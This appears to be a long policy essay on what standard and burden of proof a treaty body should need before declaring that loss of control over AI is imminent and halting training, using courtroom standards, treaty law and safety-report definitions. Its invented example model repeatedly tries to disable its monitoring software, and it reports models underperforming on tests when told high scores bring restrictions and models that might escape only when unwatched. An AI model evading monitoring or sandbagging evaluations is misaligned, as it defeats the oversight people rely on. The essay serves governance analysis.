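# Standards of proof and the costs of error in declaring that loss of control over AI is imminent

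## What the deciding body is asked to declare, and the vocabulary of proof

Loss of control over artificial intelligence occurs when AI systems act outside human control and people cannot regain it, or can regain it only by making extreme sacrifices. Experts disagree about how likely this is and how soon it could happen. One response is a conditional treaty, under which companies would keep training more capable models until a public body found that loss of control was imminent. Governments would then stop the training. The body's formal finding is the "declaration", and the binding stop that follows is the "halt". A halt covers specified training and does not by itself withdraw models that people already use.

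The whole scheme depends on the finding, so it matters a good deal what the body must establish and how sure it must be before it may act. Courts have long dealt with similar problems, and lawyers have a vocabulary for them that the treaty's designers have mostly not used.

### The conditional treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in a 2024 article for *Time*. The signatories, which would have to include the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to loss of control. The AI safety institutes, public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models, would decide how close is too close. The Observatory chose them on the grounds that they know how to run such tests and are independent of the companies that build the models. Barten (2025), in *New AI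 safety treaty paper out*, restated the idea more broadly as a pause once the institutes determine that the risks of AI, including loss of control, have become unacceptable.

The paper that Barten was announcing, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), turns this into a mechanism that begins with a compute threshold. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. More compute tends to produce more capable models, and regulators can measure it, so a threshold works as a first filter. Only development above it gets close scrutiny. Earlier proposals put the threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Scholefield and colleagues name no figure and would let the institutes set the threshold, revise it and add other measures to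 it.

The institutes, or other public bodies, would audit a model above the threshold at intervals during its development. They would run evaluations (tests of what the model can do) and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), with access to at least some of the model's inner workings as well as its answers. Accredited private firms could check the developer's security and its handling of risk. The institutes could also require the developer to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system's risk is acceptably low.

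Next, the institutes decide whether the model poses an unacceptable risk, whether from loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use. A declaration that loss of control is imminent is therefore narrower than the finding Scholefield and colleagues have in mind. A model that could help terrorists build a weapon might trigger their pause even if it remained under human control.

In the last step, the states that have joined the treaty must make sure that development of the model stops. They would check on one another by tracking the trade in AI chips, monitoring data centres remotely and inspecting them on site. The institutes would have the authority to decide but could not enforce their decisions themselves.

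A network of national institutes would have difficulty serving as the deciding body. Deep testing needs privileged access and security clearances, so an institute may be able to do it only for models built in its own country, and the others would have to accept its results. Scholefield and colleagues recommend no voting rule for cases where the others don't accept them. In 2025 the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada each had an institute or something like one. The membership lacked an official national institute from China, where five institutions did similar work between them, and Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty could not be effective without China.

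All of this is a proposal, and no such treaty was in force in early December 2026. The United States and China had agreed to much less by then. In September they agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents, but Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel. In November the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither agreement, as reported, provides for a halt to training. Before the September summit, Campbell (2026) had written in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely. The analysts in ABC News' *Is the world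 safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) were no more hopeful afterward, because both governments treat AI as a field of economic and military competition.

Even so, others have made proposals similar to the conditional brake. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that AI companies slow their progress and give outside evaluators a permanent presence. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the pace, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers, said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. Wagman's (2026) proposal in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* is closer to the treaty. Wagman, a Harvard fellow who used to work on international rules against money laundering, wants the United States and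 China to agree on early warning indicators. Specified development steps would slow or pause when those indicators showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up. Someone would still have to decide whether the indicators showed this, and how much evidence to require.

### Two ways to be wrong

Loss of control either is imminent or is not, and the deciding body either issues a declaration or does not. That gives four outcomes.

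| | Loss of control is imminent | Loss of control is not imminent |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration, so training halts | Timely halt | **False alarm** |
| No declaration, so training goes on | **Missed warning** | Training rightly continues |

A declaration that comes too late to help also counts as a missed warning.

The body has to decide whether to make the declaration without knowing whether loss of control is imminent, and it may never find out. If it halts training and no disaster follows, the alarm may have been false or the halt may have worked. A missed warning would probably become obvious in time, but needless and successful halts could remain indistinguishable indefinitely. So the body could not easily learn from its own record whether it was too quick to act.

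As long as the evidence is imperfect, no rule can eliminate both false alarms and missed warnings. If the treaty requires more proof before a declaration, there will be fewer false alarms but more missed warnings, and requiring less proof has the opposite effect.

### Burdens and standards

"Burden of proof" is a slippery phrase, because people use it for three separate things.

The burden of producing evidence is the duty to present enough evidence to justify considering the question. A party that has this duty and presents nothing loses before the deciding body weighs any evidence. In a treaty, the rules on this burden would settle who runs the tests and what happens if a developer refuses to hand over its model.

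The burden of persuasion, or burden of proof in the strict sense, determines which side loses if the evidence doesn't settle the question. *Burdens of Proof* (McCauliff, 1982) describes Judge Winter's proposal to tell jurors in civil cases simply that the defendant wins if the parties tie.

The standard of proof is how strongly the evidence must support a claim before a body may act on it. Usage is loose. For example, the "burdens" in the title of McCauliff's article are nearly all standards in this sense.

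A treaty could combine these in almost any way. It might oblige developers to supply every test result, place the burden of persuasion on the institutes, and set the standard anywhere from mere suspicion to near certainty. Scholefield and colleagues cover in fair detail who produces the evidence. They give two answers on who must persuade whom, and the two are in tension: the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, yet the pause follows if the institutes "determine" that it does. They leave the standard open, since they attach no degree of certainty to either verb.

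### The ladder of legal standards

A treaty could borrow its standards of proof from American law. In principle the required strength of proof could take any value, but Clermont observes in *Procedure's Magical Number Three* that in practice it settles into three levels: preponderance of the evidence, clear and convincing evidence, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Preponderance means that the claim is more likely true than false. Standards weaker than these trial standards govern what the police may do during an investigation, and the weakest in common use is reasonable suspicion.

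Researchers have asked judges to translate the phrases into percentages. McCauliff sent a questionnaire to all federal judges in 1981, including retired ones, and 195 filled it in. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports the answers of 124 judges, all but three of them from state trial courts, who completed a survey at training conferences between 2007 and 2012. Neither group is a random sample, because McCauliff's results cover only the judges who chose to reply and the later survey covers only judges who happened to attend the conferences.

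| Standard | Typical use | McCauliff: federal judges, 1981 (average) | *Legal Standards By The Numbers*: mostly state judges, 2007–2012 (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | A brief police stop, or a frisk for weapons | 29.6% | 42.1% |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Most civil lawsuits | 55.3% | 54.4% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Ending a parent's legal rights; many fraud cases | 75.0% | 73.4% |
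| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Criminal conviction | 90.3% | 90.1% |

The two surveys' averages barely differ for the three trial standards, although the surveys were some thirty years apart and covered different populations of judges. For reasonable suspicion, the averages are more than twelve points apart, and the answers in the later survey had a standard deviation (a measure of their spread around the average) of 22.5 points, against 5.4 for preponderance. Judges agree least about the standard that permits the earliest action, which is a problem for any treaty that would define an early trigger in words alone. They also disagree about the highest standard, reasonable doubt. Of the 171 federal judges who gave a figure for it, 21 put it at 100%.

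These percentages have no official standing. Courts express the standards in words, and McCauliff notes that the US Supreme Court attaches no percentage to any of them. In 2003 the Court held that probable cause, the standard for arrests and searches, could not be reduced to percentages. Many judges dislike assigning percentages to the standards. Several told McCauliff that the figures were misleading because the judgment is qualitative, or that the same words properly mean different things in different kinds of case.

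There is a decent case for defining the standards with numbers, though, at least outside a courtroom. *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, a review of experiments on how jurors understand the standards, reports that when the definitions included a probability, verdicts for the plaintiff became rarer as the standard rose, as intended. Definitions in words alone did not have this effect. Lay people also seem to understand the words differently from judges. In a study from around 1970 that *Legal Standards By The Numbers* summarises, judges put preponderance at about 6 on a ten-point scale, while jurors and students put it above 7. If a treaty required the staff of a safety institute, who are unlikely to be judges, to act on a preponderance without defining the term, they might well wait for stronger evidence than its drafters intended.

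The public can misunderstand the probability terms used in international climate assessments. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reserves "very likely" for probabilities above 90%, but members of the public in one survey of 556 people took the phrase to mean between 65% and 75%.

The standard of proof a court requires depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do and who should bear it. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), which McCauliff discusses, the Supreme Court explained that the two parties share the risk of error equally under a preponderance of the evidence, while under reasonable doubt society takes on almost all of it to protect the accused. Three years later, in *Santosky v. Kramer*, the Court applied this reasoning to a New York law that let the state end parents' rights in their children on a preponderance, and required clear and convincing evidence instead. An error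 in the state's favor would permanently take the child from its parents, while an error against the state would leave the child in care, and a later proceeding could still free it for adoption.

That reasoning does not fully apply to AI. In *Santosky* the drastic act was also irreversible, so a high standard of proof guarded against the worse mistake. A halt would also be drastic, but governments could lift it, while a mistaken failure to act might be irreversible.

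### One body of evidence, two answers

The outcome of a case can depend on the standard of proof, as a robbery in Washington, D.C. shows. The victim picked out a suspect from photographs and rated her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. No other evidence tied him to the crime. The trial court found him guilty, but in 2004 the District of Columbia Court of Appeals reversed by two votes to one, citing a survey in which judges said proof beyond a reasonable doubt required more certainty than that. The dissenting judge called the attempt to quantify the standard a search for "fool's gold". If the victim had instead sued for the value of her purse, she would have needed only a preponderance of the evidence, and her testimony, taken at face value, would have been enough.

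In a hypothetical case, the deciding body is in the same position. A developer is training a model, K, above the compute threshold. Before the audits, the body puts the probability that loss of control is imminent at 10%. During the audits, K repeatedly tries to switch off the software that monitors it, and the body raises its estimate to 40%. Nobody disputes the tests or the figure. Under the treaty, the body must declare if the evidence meets the standard and must not declare otherwise. If the standard is a preponderance of the evidence, training continues despite the 40% chance that loss of control is imminent. If the standard is reasonable suspicion, training must halt if the body reads that as a probability of about 30%, as the federal judges of 1981 did on average. Training continues if the body reads it as about 42%, as the later, mostly state judges did.

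## Defining loss of control and imminence so that they can be proved

A probability of 40% must refer to a clearly defined event. In the invented case of model K, two institutes could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether K is "too close to loss of control", the trigger in the Existential Risk Observatory's article for *Time*. One institute might mean that disaster could come within a year, and the other that only one working safeguard is left. Further tests of K would not settle the disagreement, because it is about what the phrase means. The later trigger in *New AI safety treaty paper out*, "unacceptable" risk, is no easier to prove, because it requires a judgment about how much risk people should tolerate.

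A treaty needs a statement that is either true or false and that some possible evidence would count against. "Loss of control" and "imminent" both need more precise definitions before they can be used in such a statement.

### What counts as loss of control

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes loss of control as a scenario in which general-purpose AI systems "come to operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". It defines control as the ability to oversee a system and to adjust or stop its behavior if it acts in unwanted ways. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that writers on the subject often don't explain what control is, or what exactly people lose when they lose it.

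The *International AI Safety Report 2026* keeps the idea of systems outside anyone's control but now requires that regaining control be "extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published six months later, still uses the older condition that there be "no clear path" to regaining control.

"Extremely costly or impossible" is the better wording for a body that has to prove loss of control. Whether a path to regaining control is clear depends partly on who has looked for one. A government that had never worked out how to shut down a data centre in an emergency would have no clear path, and its own lack of preparation would help to make the finding true. Engineers and economists can at least estimate cost and argue about it, though "extremely costly" still needs a figure or a benchmark.

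Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety research group Apollo Research, suggest where a benchmark could come from. They found no definition in the literature that officials could act on, so they plotted 12 published scenarios by how much harm each would do and how hard it would be to stop. They divided the plot into three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" causes some harm, but people can contain it fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, and possibly very expensive, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and has the most severe consequences possible, such as human extinction. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is an economic threshold that the US government already uses to identify national-level disasters.

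A declaration would have to cover bounded as well as strict loss of control, because the 2026 definition includes both. It would also have to cover an outcome that Stix and colleagues leave out of their scheme, in which people survive but are marginalized indefinitely and cannot regain control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes this possibility.

Whether K, which has repeatedly tried to switch off its monitoring software, is already out of control depends on the definition. Under a US Senate bill that counts subverting oversight as loss of control, the body might have to find that it is. Under the 2026 definition, K's behavior is only evidence that loss of control may come, as long as the developer can still shut K down easily. Stix and colleagues worry that loose definitions will lead people to raise the alarm over events that fall well short of loss of control, and that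 officials will then stop believing warnings about real cases.

Both editions of the international report also distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the people overseeing them, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI systems that they no longer exercise meaningful oversight. The declaration should probably cover only the active kind. A halt leaves existing models in use, so it would do little for a society that already relies on them too much. More capable models might well deepen that reliance, but they would do so slowly, and a treaty that provides for an emergency halt is poorly suited to slow problems.

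The body could observe only some of this directly. The 2026 edition lists three factors that would allow active loss of control: the system has sufficient capabilities, it has a propensity to use them harmfully, and its environment gives it the opportunity. The environment is the easiest to check, because inspectors can look up which networks K can reach and which actions it may take without approval. Capabilities have to be tested. Propensity is harder still to establish, because testers can count how often K misbehaves in their own set-ups but must infer what it would do elsewhere. As for recovery, a developer can rehearse shutting down only the current version of K, not next year's.

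Nobody can observe that loss of control is coming, so the body has to infer it, and there is little science to support that inference. According to the 2026 edition, experts do not agree on which combination of capabilities would be enough for loss of control, and capabilities may interact in ways that make it hard to tell when a system has crossed that threshold.

### Three meanings of "imminent"

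People call a danger imminent when it is near in time, when it is bound to happen unless someone stops it, or when this is the last chance to act. A danger can be imminent in some of these senses and not others. An asteroid on course to hit the Earth in thirty years is bound to hit unless someone deflects it, but the impact isn't near. If deflecting it takes thirty years, the last chance to act is now.

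The International Court of Justice had to interpret the word "imminent" in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. In 1989 Hungary suspended and then abandoned work it had promised to do, because it feared harm to groundwater, wildlife and Budapest's drinking water. It later pleaded a "state of ecological necessity". In international law, necessity can excuse a breach only if, among other things, the state faced a "grave and imminent peril" and had no other means of protecting itself.

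The Court equated imminence with "immediacy" or "proximity", and held that it goes far beyond possibility. But it also held that a peril can count as imminent, however far off it is, as soon as the evidence establishes that it is certain and inevitable.

Hungary could not show this. Much of the damage it feared would have come through slow natural processes whose effects were hard to assess. Much of the danger also depended on how the dams would be operated, and the two countries had not yet settled the final rules for that. A committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences had written in 1989 that a reliable forecast would require at least five years of monitoring after Gabčíkovo was finished. This precedent is awkward for AI because the best evidence about a dangerous model may also become available only after someone has built it.

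The Court addressed the last-chance question separately, by asking whether stopping work was Hungary's only option. It found that Hungary could have discharged gravel into the river to protect the bed, or treated the river water for drinking, even though treatment would have cost more. Talks that might have changed the project were also still going on.

If the conditional treaty used the bare word "imminent", governments that opposed a halt would surely cite this judgment, and K would not meet the Court's test because a 40% danger is not certain and inevitable. The drafters need not accept the Court's reading, though. The Court was interpreting an excuse for breaking a treaty, which it deliberately kept narrow, whereas a halt would carry out the conditional treaty.

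American waste law uses a much looser standard. The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 allowed the federal environmental agency to sue when waste disposal "is presenting an imminent and substantial endangerment". Congress changed "is presenting" to "may present" in 1980, and in 1984 it gave citizens a right to sue in the same terms. An appeal ruling summarised in the Environmental Law Reporter (1984) found that the phrase doesn't require an emergency.

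In *Maine People's Alliance v. Mallinckrodt* (2006), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied these words to mercury in the Penobscot River. The court said the plaintiffs' expert had seen a great deal of smoke but not yet a fire. Mallinckrodt, whose plant was a dominant source of the mercury, argued that the law required grave harm to be more likely than not. The court disagreed and required only a "reasonable prospect" of serious harm from a near-term threat. The harm did not have to be certain or appear immediately.

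In *Meghrig v. KFC Western, Inc.* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court held that "imminent" still excludes waste that no longer presents a danger, and that the endangerment must threaten to occur immediately. This is consistent with the Penobscot ruling if the threat must exist now but the damage may come later. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond (2018) reminds defendants that plaintiffs must prove imminence as a separate element and can lose their suit if they don't.

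The remedy in the Maine case also matters, because the plaintiffs were asking for a study of the river at Mallinckrodt's expense. A reasonable prospect of harm is a good basis for ordering a study, but a much weaker one for stopping an industry's most valuable work in several countries.

Both legal formulas would cause a problem in a treaty, because each puts a degree of probability into the definition before the standard of proof is applied. An American plaintiff has to show, on a preponderance of the evidence, only that waste *may* endanger someone, and can therefore win even when the harm is quite unlikely. If the treaty used the same wording, the body would have to declare in the invented case even under a preponderance standard, because it puts the chance that K will escape control at 40% and so has no real doubt that K *may* escape. If the treaty instead required the body to establish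 that loss of control was certain, 40% would fall short under any standard of proof. The standard of proof can set the required probability only if words like "may" and "certain" are left out of the claim about danger.

### Calculating the last chance

The last-chance meaning suits a treaty best, because the body has to decide whether it can safely wait. It can also be applied using arithmetic. The point of no return is the date after which a halt would no longer prevent loss of control. In the invented case, the body estimates that if K is dangerous, this point is 6 to 18 months away. Reaching a decision takes 2 months and enforcing a halt takes 1. The next review is in 4 months, with another every 4 months after that.

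| The body starts deciding | The halt takes effect | If the point of no return is at month 6 | If it is at month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Month 3 | In time | In time |
| Month 4 (next review) | Month 7 | Too late | In time |
| Month 8 | Month 11 | Too late | In time |
| Month 12 | Month 15 | Too late | In time |
| Month 16 | Month 19 | Too late | Too late |

If the body waits for the next review, the halt takes effect at month 7 (4 + 2 + 1), a month too late on the short estimate. On that estimate, the present review is the last scheduled chance to order a halt in time, even though the point of no return may be a year and a half away. On the long estimate, the body could wait until the third review after this one and still act in time.

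The result depends on the body's schedule as much as on K. With an extra review at month 2, a halt could take effect at month 5, and the body would not need to decide today. On the same evidence, a body that meets rarely or works slowly has to halt training earlier than a quick one. The least disruptive response to a danger that is imminent in this sense may be to bring the next review forward, but that helps only if better evidence will exist by then.

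A serious objection to using the short estimate is that ignorance alone could make every danger imminent. The less the body knows, the wider its range of estimates will be, and a body that knew almost nothing could say that the point of no return might come next week. The treaty can limit this by defining the short estimate, for example as the date by which the body sees a one-in-ten chance that the point of no return will have passed, assuming that the danger is real. The body would have to publish the estimate and its reasons.

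The arithmetic also assumes that there is a point of no return. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, loss of control will most likely emerge gradually. Its severity scale runs up to level 5, at which corrective measures no longer work. If the process is gradual, the treaty has to set the point of no return somewhere on such a scale, well before level 5. The choice will be somewhat arbitrary, but without it the body can't calculate how many months remain.

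### Compute, capability and risk as triggers

No instrument shows how far away the point of no return is, so a treaty needs a trigger that people can measure or estimate instead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares thresholds for compute, capability and estimated risk.

Developers can forecast training compute before training begins, but it is a poor guide to danger. A compute trigger would flag an enormous model that could do nothing on its own initiative, and miss a smaller model that its developer made dangerous after training by giving it better tools or more computing power to spend on each problem. Neither of these adds to the compute used in training. OpenAI's o3 model benefited from both, according to the 2025 edition of the international report. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute only as a first filter, as would Scholefield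 and colleagues.

Capability triggers come from "if-then commitments", which Karnofsky (2024) explains in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment. A developer or regulator names a dangerous capability, called the tripwire, and commits to having certain protections in place if a model acquires it, delaying the model if necessary. The conditional treaty developed from this idea. The *Time* article credits a paper in *Science* in which Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and others recommended such commitments.

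Karnofsky's main example of a tripwire is usefully specific. An AI crosses it if its advice would give a malicious person without deep expertise a substantial chance, perhaps above 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon in about six months with perhaps $50,000. Nobody has written an equally specific tripwire for loss of control that experts agree on, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists precursors that testers can track, including the ability to replicate autonomously and to resist shutdown.

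A capability trigger can fire when there is no danger if a model has merely memorised tasks like those in the test, or if it has the capability but no propensity or opportunity to use it. It can also fail to fire when there is danger if the testers don't elicit the model's full abilities. The 2026 edition reports that some models scored lower than usual when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. The trigger might also miss a model that falls just below the threshold on each of several capabilities that are dangerous in combination.

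Developers adopted this kind of trigger first. By mid-2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks based on capability levels, and OpenAI's required a pause in further development if a model reached the "critical" level. By early 2026, most leading developers were evaluating new models for capabilities relevant to loss of control. But a company that reaches its own trigger can usually satisfy its framework by adding protections. A treaty body cannot simply adopt a company's trigger, because to order a halt it has to conclude that the danger remains despite the protections.

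Tripwires also need what Karnofsky calls a buffer, so that they fire when the dangerous capability is near but has not yet arrived. The buffer must be large enough to cover the lead times. In the invented case, a model that just misses the tripwire at one review can go on training for 7 months before a halt at the next review takes effect. The 2026 edition reports that the time AI agents can work on their own had doubled about every 7 months since 2019. If K's danger depended on that ability and the trend held, the tripwire would have to sit at half the dangerous level, or lower if progress were faster.

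A risk trigger sets a limit on the estimated likelihood of a given harm, which is what the treaty is meant to limit. Other industries have long used such triggers. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year. Koessler and colleagues consider risk estimates for AI still highly unreliable. A risk trigger can fire when there is no danger if estimators are too pessimistic, and can fail to fire when there is danger if they are too optimistic or have overlooked the relevant scenario. A limit also gives developers a reason to produce low estimates.

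Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. This makes sense for a company deciding whether to add safeguards, but the deciding body must still estimate risk, because a standard of proof is itself a kind of risk threshold. If the body may declare only when loss of control is more likely than not, its risk threshold is 50%. The three triggers can be used in sequence. The institutes would use compute to choose which models to audit, capability results would trigger a formal inquiry, and the body would use estimated risk to decide whether to issue a declaration.

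### A proposition about K

For the invented case, the body could put the following to the proof:

> If training of K continues, within 18 months K or a model developed from it will reach a point after which people cannot stop or correct it, or can do so only at a cost above the treaty's limit. On the short estimate, that point comes before a halt decided at the next scheduled review could take effect.

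The first sentence contains neither "may" nor "certain". The body's 40% is the probability that this sentence is true, and the standard of proof determines whether 40% is enough. The second sentence only requires comparing month 6 with month 7. Because that comparison uses the short estimate, it already allows for the danger arriving early, and the body should not lower the standard of proof for the same reason.

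The body would not have to prove why K might escape control. The proposition would be true whether K had acquired goals that its developer never intended or somebody had instructed it to resist interference. The body also would not have to show that K would take charge of anything. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it.

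The body would have to show that loss of control depends on continued training. If the danger came entirely from models already in use, the first sentence would be false and a halt would be the wrong remedy. The developer would know what to contest. It could show that K has no access to the systems it would need, that operators could shut down K and its successors at a cost below the limit, or that the short estimate should be 9 months, so the next review will be soon enough.

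## Deciding who carries the burden of proof

The deciding body now has a definite claim about K and puts the probability that it is true at 40%. The institutes have not shown that loss of control is coming, nor has the developer shown that it isn't, but K's training must still either stop or continue. The burden of persuasion determines which, and the conditional treaty places that burden on both sides at once.

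Scholefield and colleagues ask that the institutes "be convinced" that a model's risk is acceptable, but would pause development only if the institutes "determine" that it is not. Both tests give the same result for a plainly harmless or plainly dangerous model, but they give opposite results for a model such as K, which an institute thinks has a 40% chance of escaping control. The institute is not convinced that K is safe, so K fails the "convinced" test. But it has not determined that K will escape, so under the "determine" test nobody has to pause development.

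An institute could try to get around this by saying it is quite sure that a 40% chance of disaster is itself an unacceptable risk. Most people would probably agree about 40%, but they would disagree with each other about 10% or 3%. The decision would then depend on the meaning of "unacceptable", which nobody had agreed on.

On the wording alone, a government that wanted K's training to continue would have the better argument, because Scholefield and colleagues require a pause only after a determination of unacceptable risk. But they also let the institutes demand a safety case, in which the developer has to "prove that risks are kept below quantified levels", and a developer that can't do this presumably fails. The proposals they reviewed disagree about who carries the burden of proof, which may be why their own treaty is unclear about it.

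### When the burden changes the outcome

How often the burden of persuasion matters depends on the standard of proof. If the authority has to prove danger, training halts once the probability of danger reaches the standard, but if the developer has to prove safety, training halts unless the probability of safety does. The table uses round figures close to the judges' averages.

| Standard of proof | If the authority must prove danger, training halts when the probability of danger is | If the developer must prove safety, training halts when the probability of danger is | K, at 40% |
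|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance (more than 50%) | above 50% | 50% or more | Continues under either rule |
| Clear and convincing (75%) | 75% or more | above 25% | Halts only if the developer has the burden |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt (90%) | 90% or more | above 10% | Halts only if the developer has the burden |

Under a preponderance standard, the burden of proof affects the outcome only when the probability is exactly 50%, but under the highest standard it affects nearly every case between 10% and 90%, which includes most of the cases people would dispute. Requiring developers to prove safety would therefore change very little if they only had to prove it on a preponderance. K's developer could meet that standard with the 60% chance that K is safe, and continue.

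The burden and standard of proof are partly interchangeable. A rule that makes the developer prove that training is at least 75% likely to be safe halts training in the same cases as a rule that lets the authority halt it whenever the probability of danger exceeds 25%. The treaty still has to assign the burden, because a single number would be enough only if the body always had a reliable probability to compare with it. The institutes may disagree widely, or the developer may have kept them away from the model, and then only the burden can settle the case. The burden also affects which side looks for evidence.

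### Making the authority prove danger

In *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024), the researcher Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove that a model is dangerous. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Righetti argues that existing tests are no good for this. A model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. It may answer every biology question correctly and still be no help to an amateur who wants to make a weapon.

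Righetti therefore wants tests whose results would unambiguously persuade policymakers and the public that a step like pausing development was justified. His hypothetical example is a randomised controlled trial of whether non-experts could create a bioweapon. Researchers would presumably give AI help to some randomly chosen participants and not to others. He suggests starting from a result that would convince people and working backwards to a test that somebody could run.

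There is a good case for putting the burden on the authority. A halt would stop companies from doing expensive work that they are otherwise free to do. The institutes would also depend on governments to enforce it, and two of those governments are rivals that might each suspect the other of using the treaty to catch up. A demonstration that any minister could understand would do more to persuade them than a table of test scores. Putting the burden on the authority would also make it somewhat harder for an institute to halt a foreign competitor's model for commercial reasons.

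The main objection is that people may be unable to prove the danger until it is too late to act. In a bioweapon trial, researchers could have the participants practise on harmless materials and stop well short of a weapon. Loss of control has no obvious harmless substitute. The most convincing proof that people could not regain control of an AI system would be a failed attempt to do so. Weaker evidence, such as K's attempts to switch off its monitoring software during an audit, lets the developer reply that real operators would have stopped it. Hungary had similar trouble proving the danger from its dams on the Danube.

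K's timetable leaves little time for an ambitious trial. On the short estimate, the point of no return is 6 months away, and deciding on and enforcing a halt takes 3 months. A trial longer than 3 months would finish too late, even if the body convened on the day the results came in.

The authority would also have to prove its case with evidence that the developer holds, since the developer has the model, the training records and the staff who understand them. Requiring the developer to hand over all its evidence would solve only part of this problem, because a developer that expects its own tests to count against it has a reason not to test thoroughly.

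Compulsory reporting doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on an American bill called the FRONTIER Act, considers a requirement that developers report every escape by a model from its test environment. Developers could respond by training the model to stop trying to escape or, perhaps without meaning to, by training it to try only when nobody is watching. Outsiders would see fewer reports in both cases.

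### Making the developer prove safety

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil take the opposite view in *Taking Control* (2023). According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies in other high-risk industries commonly must. A lack of evidence that a system is dangerous would not be enough. This rule gives developers, who have the best access to the evidence, the strongest reason to look for it.

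A developer could try to meet the burden by showing that the model lacks the capabilities it would need to do serious harm. It would be more demanding to show that the model would be safe even with those capabilities. Miotti and Wasil would ideally have developers prove that they understand how a system reaches its conclusions. They concede that nobody can do this in practice, and suggest that regulators might settle for a broader assessment of whether the risks stay below certain levels. In *Affirmative Safety* (2024), Wasil and others list evidence that a developer might offer about a model's outputs, internal workings and training, but acknowledge that the relevant research is at an early stage.

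A safety case organises such evidence. The developer identifies the hazards, works out how each could lead to harm, evaluates the measures against it, and argues that the remaining risk is below the regulator's maximum. The format comes from industries where engineers can quantify most of these steps. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal is for a reactor to suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Engineers can estimate this frequency partly from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable data on an AI model's intentions.

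For now, a safety case for AI is likely to depend on the model's inability to cause harm. The developer tests the model for a dangerous capability and, if the tests don't find it, argues that the model can't do the corresponding harm. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, have published a sketch of such an argument about cyberattacks. In a 2024 paper on safety cases, Marie Buhl and others expect that later cases may rest on mathematical models and formal proofs.

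A developer can argue that its model is too weak to be dangerous only until the model becomes more capable. Righetti's asymmetry helps the developer of a weak model, because failing a capability test is decent evidence of safety. Once the model passes, the developer loses its easiest argument, but the authority still hasn't proved much. K has reached this stage, since its developer can't say that K is incapable of attacking its monitoring software when K has done so repeatedly.

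The main objection to this burden is that nobody may be able to meet it with present methods. Evaluators can't anticipate every situation in which a model might do harm, and small changes in the wording of a question can change the result considerably. The British institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify that a system is safe. If the treaty required developers to prove safety to a high standard, the body might have to halt every model above the compute threshold, including harmless ones, at its first audit.

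Some people would welcome that result because they think a company shouldn't build a product it can't show is safe. This position is coherent, but it supports a ban rather than a conditional treaty, in which governments agree to let training continue until somebody finds a particular danger. Putting the burden on the authority has a matching defect, because the treaty would never be used against a danger that nobody could prove in time. With present methods, a strict burden on either side comes close to deciding every difficult case in advance.

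### What the drafts require

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with current methods to be catastrophic, argues openly for a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need the coalition's approval, and smaller runs would not. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so developers had already passed the proposed ceiling.

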